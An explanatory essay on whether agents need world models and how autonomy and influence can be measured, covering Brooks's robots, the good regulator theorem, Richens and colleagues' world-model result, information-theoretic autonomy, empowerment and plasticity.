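In the 1980s a typical robot used its sensors to build a map, planned a route on the map and then moved. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" that this was the wrong approach, because the map goes out of date while the robot is planning. He said that the world is its own best model, since the robot can look at it again at any time and get current information.

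Brooks's robots had layers of control, each of which connected sensors to motors without waiting for a central planner. The lowest layer might move the robot away from obstacles, the next make it wander and a third send it towards distant places. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Part of its control system drove it until a can was in front of its arm, but sent the arm no message. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The parts worked together through their effects on the world, with no shared record of where the can was.

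Even Herbert comes close to having representations in the minimal sense. The stillness of its wheels carried information about the can and guided the arm. It could also mislead the arm, which would have reached for a can that was not there if somebody had held the robot in place. Brooks did not deny this minimal kind of representation. A later history with the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as rejecting traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowing "representations which are partial models of the world". His argument is a good one against detailed central maps, but not against representation altogether.

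The online essay *Feedback is central to agency* uses trees to make a similar argument. A tree puts less growth into shaded branches, regrows a lost limb and adapts its roots when its water source moves. As far as anyone knows, it does this without internal search. A self-driving car, by contrast, simulates the results of many possible plans before choosing one. The essay treats beliefs as a by-product of dividing this work into perception and planning. A car could in theory search for explanations of its raw sensor data and for plans at the same time, but it would have to store all its data and repeat a lot of computation.

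The essay contains no plant biology, and it shows at most that adaptive behaviour does not require search. A tree could represent something without simulating anything. For example, many trees prepare for winter when the days get shorter, so some inner state tracks day length and guides the preparation. If the autumn is unusually warm, the tree may drop its leaves too early.

Herbert, the tree and the bacterium each do a few things in a familiar kind of environment. They are good evidence that such agents can manage without a world model, but not that an agent with many different goals could.

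### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) made a famous attempt to prove that control requires a model. They studied regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances, and gave the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture all vary, and the hunter's brain has to compensate so that the shot still hits.

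In the theorem, an event *s* in the system and a response *r* by the regulator together determine an outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are: *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*). It is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

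The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event with *r*<sub>1</sub> and sometimes with *r*<sub>2</sub>, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other can make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator gives to one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it would do equally well using only one of them.

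Conant and Ashby call a successful and efficient regulator a model of the system it regulates, because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping". They conclude that the brain, if it is such a regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

This is much more than they proved. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that *h* may be constant, which means the regulator can give the same response to every event. A watchman who locks the gate every evening, whoever is about, would then count as a model of the neighbourhood's burglars. The theorem also does not require the regulator to store anything. A pure reflex satisfies *r* = *h*(*s*) because it gives the same response to the same event.

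The measure of success is strange too. Suppose days are either hot or cold, and a machine can either heat or cool a room. A machine that heats on hot days and cools on cold ones makes the room uncomfortable every day. Its outcomes have zero entropy, so by this measure it is as good a regulator as one that always makes the room comfortable.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge some of these limits. They accept that not every optimal regulator is a model, though they say the exceptions are unnecessarily complex. They also admit that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that it might seem possible to make almost any claim true by choosing the right one.

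johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a real model. Suppose it has to reduce everything it has observed to a short summary before it learns which task it will face. It cannot store the right response, because that depends on the task, and it does not have room for all its observations. The best thing to store is what the observations imply about the state of the system. This is a much better argument for internal representation than the original theorem, and it fits the driver well. A driver remembers that there is a car in the next lane because that could matter for many different manoeuvres.

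In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but weaken what having a model means. An observer chooses a set of good conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. A system is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it stays within the good conditions for ever. The observer can then interpret each of the system's inner states as a belief that the environment is in one of the conditions that can occur with that state. For example, if a thermostat's contact is closed only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees during normal operation, the observer can read the closed contact as the belief that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently as the system acts and senses.

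Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its only "belief", which never changes, is that the world is in one of the conditions in which the door stays open. A detective's beliefs change as the evidence rules out suspects. Both are good regulators under the theorem. Virgo and colleagues think the difference lies in how far a system is "intertwined" with its environment, but they do not yet have a measure of this. They also stress that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. The theorem therefore supports Dennett's approach to belief more than the requirement that an agent have representations of its own.

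### The internal model principle

Engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, that does concern the inside of the controller. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), under suitable assumptions, a controller that can compensate for a whole class of disturbances contains a model of whatever produces them, and can use that model to generate signals that cancel the disturbances.

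According to *Regulation without calibration* (2025), the clearest success of this theory is integral control, which deals with disturbances that are constant but of unknown size. Suppose a car's cruise control must hold a steady speed on a hill that pulls the car back with a force of 300 newtons. A simple controller might add 100 newtons of thrust for every km/h by which the car is too slow. The car would then settle at 3 km/h below the target, because the controller produces 300 newtons only when the error is that large. An integral controller instead keeps increasing the thrust for as long as the car is too slow. When the error reaches zero, the controller stops increasing the thrust and has stored a value of exactly 300 newtons.

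When there is no error, the stored value stays constant, as does the pull of the hill. In this sense the controller contains a model of a constant disturbance, which engineers write as dθ/d*t* = 0. The stored value is also a fairly good example of a representation, because it matches the pull of the hill, controls the engine and can be wrong. For example, when the road levels out, the value is too high and the car goes too fast until the controller reduces it.

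The methyl groups in *E. coli* work in much the same way, building up or disappearing until the receptors return to their usual level of activity. Their number therefore comes to match a steady background of food. Baltieri and colleagues note that biologists use the internal model principle to study this kind of adaptation in organisms as simple as bacteria.

The principle still supports few conclusions about agents in general. Its standard proofs need several assumptions, one of which Baltieri and colleagues find "rather difficult to motivate". The model covers only the disturbances that the controller can handle, so the cruise control has no model of roads or other cars. The beliefs that Baltieri and colleagues attribute to the controller track the disturbance as a correctly set clock tracks the time, without depending on what the controller senses.

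### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They present this result as an answer to the question Brooks raised.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually reach any state from any other. A world model is a set of estimates of the probabilities *P*.

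A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or on the next step, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ = 0, no agent could do better, though even the best agent may often fail. The definition does not restrict how the agent works or how it learned.

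The proof recovers the probabilities from either-or choices. Suppose a robot can press a stiff switch that works 60% of the time, and an experimenter wants to infer this number from the robot's behaviour alone. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. If it starts by pressing the switch, the switch must then work at most *k* times in the next 25 attempts. If it starts by ringing a bell, the switch must work more than *k* times in the next 25 attempts. The robot's first move shows which outcome it considers more likely.

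The experimenter then repeats the question with different values of *k*. For *k* = 14, the switch has a 59% chance of working more than 14 times, so an optimal robot rings the bell. For *k* = 15, it has a 58% chance of working at most 15 times, so the robot presses the switch. The robot's choice changes at 15 out of 25, which gives an estimate of 0.6. If the experimenter does this for every state, action and result, the estimates make up a complete world model.

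A less competent robot may change its choice too early or too late when the two chances are similar. More attempts reduce this problem, because the proportion of successes is then more likely to be close to the true probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, this is √[0.5 / (*n* − 1)]. At depth 51, the error is at most √0.01 = 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, getting back to the switch and having it work or fail, and the first move adds one, so depth 51 corresponds to 25 attempts. The bound grows quite slowly as the agent gets worse:

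| Goal depth | Attempts | Largest error if the agent does as well as possible | If it succeeds half as often as possible | If it succeeds a tenth as often as possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its competence extends to very long goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be 0.02, twice the probability. So an agent can be competent at this depth without learning about every rare event.

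By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that optimises only for the next step need not reveal anything about these probabilities. If all of the agent's actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is equally good, so the same behaviour is optimal whether the switch works 1% or 99% of the time. Short-sighted agents may still have a model, but they can behave optimally without one. The theorem therefore does not refute Brooks. Nobody could give Herbert a new goal with fifty steps, and the theorem does not apply to a robot, tree or bacterium that cannot pursue such goals.

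### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and used questions that were easier to state than those in the proof. For example, an agent might have to choose whether to aim for a switch working seven times in a row or failing on a single try. If the switch works 80% of the time, seven successes in a row have a 21% chance and one failure has a 20% chance, so the agent should choose the successes. Eight successes in a row have only a 17% chance, so if the question asks for eight, the agent should choose the failure. From these two choices alone, one can infer that the switch works between about 80% and 81% of the time.

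Increasing the depth of the goals from 10 to 600 cut the average error in the recovered probabilities from 0.066 to 0.031 for the agents with the most training, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with the least, presumably because the least-trained agents had little accurate knowledge to recover. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence, but the method still worked well on average.

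These agents already contained an explicit world model, which they learned in training and used for planning. The method had access only to the agents' choices, not to this model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It does not test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a model would have to acquire one.

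### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can always see the state of its environment, neither of which is true of most animals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If an agent sometimes chooses at random, the experimenter has to look at which first move is more probable. This works only if δ is less than one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every question would achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success and reveal nothing. The estimates are also less precise. For a probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, the largest error after 25 attempts is about 0.18 instead of 0.1, though it still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

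The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can't tell whether it has reached the switch or whether the switch has worked, but it can still succeed. The goals have no deadline, so if it wanders at random, it is certain to reach the switch eventually. The only decision that matters is the first one, between "at most *k* times" and "more than *k* times", and to make it well the agent must know how likely the switch is to work.

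Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and explains that it depends on the goals referring to the real states of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that could not tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing anything about them. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. These are serious limits on how far the extension applies to animals, which usually have to act in time and can learn only from what they sense. The extension is more convincing on randomness, where it shows that an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment just by acting unpredictably.

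Cifuentes also proves that the original theorem assumes a more general agent than necessary. Goals with only two alternatives, like the choice between seven successes and one failure, are enough to recover the model, and the error shrinks faster as their depth increases.

### Is the recovered model one that the agent uses?

Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" has no settled meaning and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. In this broad sense, having a model may mean little more than carrying information, as tree rings do.

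The robot with the switch could work from a table like the ones Russell and Norvig describe, with a separate row for every goal and situation. One row would list ringing the bell as the action when *k* is 14, and another would list pressing the switch when *k* is 15. The experimenter would still recover a probability of 0.6, but nothing in the robot would represent that probability or guide the robot by standing in for the switch. The information would be spread across thousands of rows, and only the experimenter would combine it.

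Cifuentes notes that the number of goals in the theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth, so this table, like the one for chess, would be far too long to write out. Storing each probability once and calculating the choices from it would take much less space, so a very general agent probably uses a world model. johnswentworth's argument about bottlenecks supports the same conclusion. Neither argument proves this, since an agent might instead rely on many shortcuts, each of which works for one family of goals.

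An experiment could settle the matter in a particular case. Suppose researchers find an inner state that seems to store how often the switch works. They change that state to correspond to 90% instead of 60%, without changing the real switch. If the robot uses the state as a representation of the switch, its behaviour should change in many ways at once. In the either-or questions, it should change its choice at *k* = 23 instead of 15. It should also rely on the switch in tasks where it used to look for another source of light. If the robot used the table instead, altering one row would change only one choice. If altering the state changed nothing, the state would carry information that the robot does not use.

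Researchers already test whether artificial neural networks use internal representations by altering those representations and checking whether the output changes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board inside it and altered that representation. The network's predictions then changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used a representation of the current state of the game. A world model would also have to predict how the state changes, so testing for one means altering the system's predictions about the effects of its actions.

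Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. That would be a problem for a proof that every capable agent has a model, but less so for an experiment on one agent, because the agent may fail to respond as expected.

The mutant bacteria are a natural version of the same experiment. Changing the number of methyl groups changes how often the cell tumbles, so the cell uses them. But they affect almost no other behaviour, so the result is hard to interpret. The methyl groups could be said to represent the recent concentration of food, or simply to set how often the cell tumbles, and both descriptions predict the same swimming. The robot's stored probability, by contrast, would affect many different choices, and the simplest explanation of what those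 choices had in common would be that the probability represents how often the switch works.

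## How independent and how influential must an agent be?

Under the four-part definition, a robot with an accurate model of its surroundings is not an agent if it does only what an operator tells it to do or cannot change anything around it. However, the definition does not specify how independent or influential an agent must be, or what independence means.

### Three meanings of independence

Boden (2008), in *Autonomy: What Is It?*, called "autonomy" a buzzword in research on artificial life, and warned that attempts to clarify it might not be equivalent or even consistent with one another. At least three of its meanings matter for agency:

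- **Present input does not settle the behaviour.** The system's own state, such as its memory, also makes a difference to what it does.
- **Nobody else controls the system.**
- **The system has goals of its own.**

(Autonomy as self-maintenance, in the sense of Barandiaran and colleagues, is more demanding than any of these.)

A child's remote-controlled car is not independent in any of the three ways. It turns left whenever the child pushes the lever left, the child controls it, and it has no goals.

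A software agent asked to find the cheapest train to Vienna is independent in some ways but not others. It may respond differently to the same web page depending on what it has already found, so its current input alone does not determine its behaviour. Nobody directs its individual steps, though the user can stop it at any time. But the user gave it its goal, and it would have looked for a flight to Oslo if asked.

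An accountant at a large firm has their own goals, such as buying a house, but is not free from control, because the firm decides which accounts they work on and can overrule them. The software agent has a memory that shapes its behaviour, but it has no goals of its own.

An accountant still acts when preparing accounts for a client they dislike, and a soldier still acts when obeying an order, so agency can't require freedom from other people's authority. The software agent is a better test of whether an agent needs its own goals, and the answer depends on the view of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues would say it is not an agent, but it can count as one under the four-part definition, which does not mention goals. Unlike the other two, the toy car has nothing inside it that helps to determine what it does. This suggests that the independence an agent needs is mostly the first and least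 demanding kind.

### Autonomy as the absence of authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a proposal from September 2026, defines autonomy by whether anyone has authority over an agent. A *mandate* is a record that someone creates, and can revoke, of what the agent may do on their behalf. The proposal calls an agent "delegated" while a mandate is in force and "autonomous" otherwise.

On this definition, an agent can be autonomous wherever its goals came from. If a company builds an agent, gives it a goal and then gives up all authority over how it pursues that goal, the agent is autonomous. An agent can also be autonomous if it has an owner, even one who can switch it off. A self-driving car is delegated, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. In the proposal's terms, the car's ability to drive without help is "operational self-sufficiency", which both delegated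 and autonomous agents can have.

This makes it fairly clear that the person who gave an agent a mandate must answer for what it does under that mandate, and that the owner must answer for anything else it does.

The main objection is that authority over a robot's goals is not the same as control over the robot. Suppose an owner has given up all authority over a robot's goals but switches it off for a day whenever it does something the owner dislikes. If the robot learns from experience, it will soon do what the owner wants. Now suppose a scientist gives another robot a mandate to study penguins and is then out of contact for five years. Under the proposal, the first robot is autonomous and the second is delegated, though the second is much freer from anyone's control. The definition also lets a robot become autonomous just because someone gave up a right, even if nothing changes in the robot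 or in how anyone treats it. It is therefore better as an account of responsibility than of the independence that agency requires.

### An information measure of autonomy

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed a measure of autonomy that is closest to the first of the three meanings. It is the amount that a system's own past tells us about its next state, beyond what the environment's past already tells us. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it as a difference between two entropies:

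*A* = *H*(*S′* | *E*) − *H*(*S′* | *S*, *E*)

*S* is the system's present state, *S′* is its next state and *E* is the history of the environment. The first term is our uncertainty about *S′* when we know only *E*, and the second is our uncertainty about *S′* when we also know *S*.

If the child drives the toy car forwards and backwards in turn, anyone who knows what the child has done with the lever knows what the car will do next. The first term is therefore zero, and the car has no autonomy. If a lamp turns itself on and off every second, someone who knows only its surroundings has an even chance of guessing whether it will be on, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who can see the lamp has no uncertainty, so the lamp's autonomy is 1 bit.

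### Noise and isolation

A device that tosses a coin at every step has zero autonomy under this measure. Knowing the device's present state doesn't help to predict the next toss, so both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero. It may seem simpler to measure autonomy only by how badly the environment predicts what a system does, but that would make the device as autonomous as any system with two options.

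However, the measure gives a different result if the device stores each toss and acts on it one step later. Its present state then includes the toss that will determine its next action, so its autonomy is 1 bit. An observer who sees only the actions could not tell the two devices apart. Bertschinger (2009), a research report also called *Autonomy*, describes autonomy and memory as closely related, and this example shows that the memory can contain anything, even noise. Conversely, when a hare zigzags at random to escape a fox, the measure does not count the random part of its path as autonomy, though the randomness helps it escape.

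An isolated system poses the opposite problem, because it can be very predictable from its own past. Suppose a clock in a sealed box shows one of twelve hours and was set at random. We can predict its next reading exactly from its present one, and knowing its surroundings doesn't help. Its autonomy is log<sub>2</sub> 12, or 3.58 bits, which is more than the lamp's, even though the clock neither senses nor affects its surroundings.

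If someone has set the same clock correctly, its autonomy falls to zero, even though its mechanism is unchanged. The environment's history includes the time of day, which is enough to predict what the clock will show.

### When a system and its environment affect each other

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed their measure for systems that cannot influence their environment. If a system controls its environment completely, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and measuring only how well the system's present state predicts its next one, *A*\* = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *S*). Including that history may make the environment seem to explain behaviour that the system produced. For example, a robot might alternate between working and resting, and switch on a light in the room whenever it works. The light predicts what the robot will do next only because the robot controls the light.

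The two formulas can give very different results:

| System | Autonomy given the environment's history | Autonomy ignoring the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy car that a child drives forwards and backwards in turn | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Device that acts on a new coin toss at every step | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Device that acts on the previous coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sealed clock, set at random | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits |
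| Sealed clock, set correctly | 0 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Lamp whose button someone presses at random | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second formula is wrong for a system that somebody else controls, such as the toy car. The car's movements are regular, so each can be predicted from the one before, but the regularity comes from the child controlling it.

The lamp with a button is hard for both formulas. Each press switches it between on and off, so predicting its next state requires knowing both whether it is on now and whether the button is pressed. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, explain the formulas' disagreement by dividing the information into parts. Both formulas count information that only the system's state provides. The first also counts information that the system and environment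 provide only in combination, while the second also counts information that either one would provide alone. All the information about the lamp's next state comes from the combination, so only the first formula counts it. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases one cannot attribute the result to the system or the environment alone.

Most animals are in this mixed situation, since they both influence their surroundings and respond to them. If we know how the parts affect each other, we can use Bertschinger and colleagues' causal version of the measure, which involves intervening on the system instead of only observing it. If someone opens the box and moves the hands of the correctly set clock, its next reading will follow from the new position and not from the time of day. This shows that the clock determines its own next state, even though its readings were correlated with the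 time of day.

An intervention still does not make the clock an agent. Albantakis distinguishes how far a system determines its own states from how far its internal mechanisms determine its actions, and the clock scores well only on determining its own states. The information measure also does not measure whether a system is free from another's authority or has its own goals, so the accountant could keep the same score after resigning to become self-employed.

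### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani motivate the measure in *Empowerment* (2013) by observing that owning a corkscrew is better than not owning one, even for someone with no wine to open. People seem to value options before they know what they will need them for.

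The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the greatest amount of information that can get through:

𝔈 = max *I*(*A*<sub>*t*</sub>; *S*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action, *S*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the sensor state that follows (not the state of the whole system, as above), and *I* is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent *could* do, not what it does.

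If every action has a definite result, the calculation is simple. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is:

| Where the agent is | What it senses | Outcomes it can tell apart | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
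| In the open | Its exact position | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Beside one wall | Its exact position | 4 | 2 bits |
| In a corner | Its exact position | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| In a locked cell one square wide | Its exact position | 1 | 0 bits |
| In the open | Only its column | 3 | 1.58 bits |

In the corner, two of the four moves fail, which has the same result as staying put. In the locked cell, all four fail. In the last row, the agent can still reach five squares, but it can tell only three outcomes apart because moving north, moving south and staying put all leave it in the same column.

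Counting possible outcomes is not enough when actions have uncertain results. The mouse on the icy floor may end up on either side whatever it does, and it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it senses which side it is on, its empowerment is 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit on a dry floor. If it reached the chosen side 50% of the time, its choice would make no difference and its empowerment would be zero.

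Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead it is measured. An agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid room has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field, because no wall blocks either agent's first move. After two steps, the agent in the field can be on any of 13 squares (3.70 bits) and the one in the room on any of nine (3.17 bits). After three steps, the agent in the field can be on any of 25 squares, while the one in the room is still limited to nine.

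In a maze of ten by ten squares, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. With 100 steps, these differences would disappear, because the agent could reach every square from every other and its empowerment would be log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

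### Why unsensed influence counts for nothing

In another example from Klyubin and colleagues, there is a box in the middle of the grid. If the agent can push the box but senses only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it can also sense where the box is, its empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. The agent has the same effect on the world in both cases, but it can tell the results apart only when it senses the box.

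If the box cannot move, it lowers the agent's empowerment by blocking the agent's way, whether or not the agent can sense it. Empowerment therefore requires that the agent both influence and sense the same thing.

This follows from the definition, since a signal that never reaches the receiver carries no information. It also makes sense because Salge and colleagues want a measure that an organism could use to guide its behaviour from the information available to it, and an animal cannot learn to repeat an effect it never notices. They also suggest that a species that can no longer affect something may as well lose its ability to sense it.

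But influence in the four-part definition is the difference that actions make to the environment, not to the agent's later sensations. Someone who plants an acorn and moves abroad has influenced the field where the oak grows, even if this adds nothing to their empowerment. Empowerment therefore measures only part of an agent's influence. (Effects that an agent never detects also limit how well it can know what it has done.)

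The choice of sensors can also make empowerment too high. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken. It can tell all its action sequences apart wherever it is, so its empowerment is always at the maximum. In the locked cell, such an agent would have 2.32 bits of empowerment because it could tell which of the four walls it had tried to walk through. A useful measure of influence has to exclude such records, so someone has to decide what counts as the environment.

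In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) build this choice into their version of empowerment with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future an agent wants to control. They also show that an agent's empowerment depends on other agents, because each agent's actions add noise to the others' channels and reduce their capacity. In their simulation, two agents joined by a tendon each tried to increase their own empowerment. The agents cooperated when their strengths were similar, but when one was much stronger, it came to dominate the other.

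### Being shaped and shaping

An agent has to respond to its environment as well as affect it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the extent to which its observations influence its actions. A system that always does the same thing, or whose actions depend only on the time or on what it did before, has no plasticity. The sealed clock therefore has none, even though its autonomy can be 3.58 bits.

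Abel and colleagues measure plasticity and empowerment with a form of *directed information*, which counts only the influence of earlier events on later ones. Plasticity is the sum, over all steps, of how much the observations so far help predict the next action, given the actions already taken. Empowerment is the same sum with the roles of actions and observations swapped.

An agent observes its environment's outputs, and the environment receives the agent's actions as inputs. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob playing poker. Each player observes the other's actions, so Alice's power to affect what Bob does equals Bob's capacity to respond to her. If Alice has more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, which makes her more empowered and gives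 Bob more to respond to.

An agent also cannot maximize both its influence on its observations and their influence on its actions over the same period. Suppose an agent and its environment exchange signals for ten rounds, and each has two signals to choose from. The influence in the two directions adds up to the total information that the actions and observations share, which cannot be more than ten bits. If the agent has eight bits of influence on its observations, they can have at most two bits of influence on its actions.

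Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can learn most from the light but cannot control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and learns something from it.

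The trade-off applies only within the same stretch of time, so it is less severe than it sounds. An agent can observe first and then use what it has learned. For example, a general might listen to scouts in the morning and give orders in the afternoon.

### Are both quantities enough for agency?

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This criterion is attractively simple, and it explains why neither the clock, which nothing can influence, nor a spectator who can't influence anything is an agent.

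However, the result depends on whether one measures actual or possible influence. In a deterministic environment, an agent's actions determine what it will observe. Its observations could not have been different, so Abel and colleagues' measure gives it no plasticity. By this measure, a mouse that turns round whenever it meets a wall would have no plasticity in a fixed maze, even though it responds to the walls. Abel and colleagues reply that the environment may still look random to an agent with limited memory, and that one could instead measure how observations affect the agent's inner states.

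The symmetry between agent and environment creates the same problem for empowerment. If an agent's observations determine its actions, its actual behaviour adds no information of its own to the channel, so it has no empowerment. A driver who always brakes at a red light would have no influence on the car. One can avoid both results by asking how the agent *would* respond in other environments, and what *could* happen if something else chose its actions. Abel and colleagues' definitions allow this because one can take the maximum over a set of environments or ways of choosing actions.

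But on the reading that avoids these results, a thermostat is an agent again. Excluding it takes a further condition, such as Kenton and colleagues' requirement that an agent adjust its behavior when its actions have a different effect.

### Is a prisoner less of an agent?

In the locked cell on the grid, empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues write that, from the perspective of empowerment, this is equivalent to the agent's death. A real prisoner still has some influence, because they can talk, write and pace the room, but they have much less than a free person. If agency depended on the amount of influence, imprisonment would make someone less of an agent.

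MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency with causal models, treat the number of options an agent has and the influence of its choices as two of several dimensions of agency. Others include how quickly and effectively it adapts, and how coherently it pursues long-term goals. On this view, a prisoner has less agency on the first two dimensions but may have as much as before on the others. The researchers do not use the word "agent" for a completely paralysed person who has no way to choose an action. In their account, agency also depends on which variables a model contains, so a man whose sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass.

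The prisoner seems to be equally an agent, but less powerful. If the guard unlocks the door, the prisoner can walk out, look for a lawyer or go home without gaining any new ability. A sack of potatoes in the same cell has equally little influence on where it is, but unlocking the door makes no difference to what it does. The prisoner differs from the potatoes in being able to use an opportunity, and the same is true of a paralysed person who knows what they would do if they could move. Long confinement can reduce someone's agency by damaging their ability to plan and make decisions, but that is a different loss from being locked in.

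The definition of empowerment supports this distinction. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it depends on what the agent's situation allows, not on how the agent actually chooses. If someone replaced the prisoner's brain with a device that moved their limbs at random, but left their body, senses and cell unchanged, their empowerment would stay the same, but a measure of their agency should change.

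The requirement that an agent can influence its environment more plausibly means that it must be able to influence some environment it could be in. If it meant that the agent must have an opportunity now, locking a door could turn an agent into a non-agent. The requirement therefore sets a very low minimum, and any influence above it affects how powerful an agent is rather than whether it is one.

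### Influence and the ability to reach goals

Even as a measure of power, empowerment can be misleading because it ignores what the agent wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compared it in November 2026 with a measure based on goals. For each goal on a list, one asks how likely a person would be to reach it if they tried. The person's power is then

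log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>,

where *C*(*g*) is the chance of reaching goal *g*, which can also count for less the longer it takes. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and a larger value gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably.

In their main example, a person has three steps, there are four possible goals, and a robot can set up the person's controls in one of two ways. The first gives the person seven switches, none of which helps with any goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options per step, 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 possible sequences, and an empowerment of 9 bits. The second freezes the switches but lets the person reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which gives 13 possible histories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits.

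A robot maximising the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches. Filling prison cells with light switches would raise the inmates' empowerment in the same way. On the goal-based measure, the second set-up is worth log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, and the first is worth log<sub>2</sub> 0, or minus infinity, because every probability in the sum is zero.

The mouse on the ice shows another difference. If it ends up on the side it chose only 25% of the time, its empowerment is 0.19 bits, the same as when the chance is 75%, because its choice is equally informative about where it will end up. But it will usually miss the cheese unless it learns to choose the side away from the cheese.

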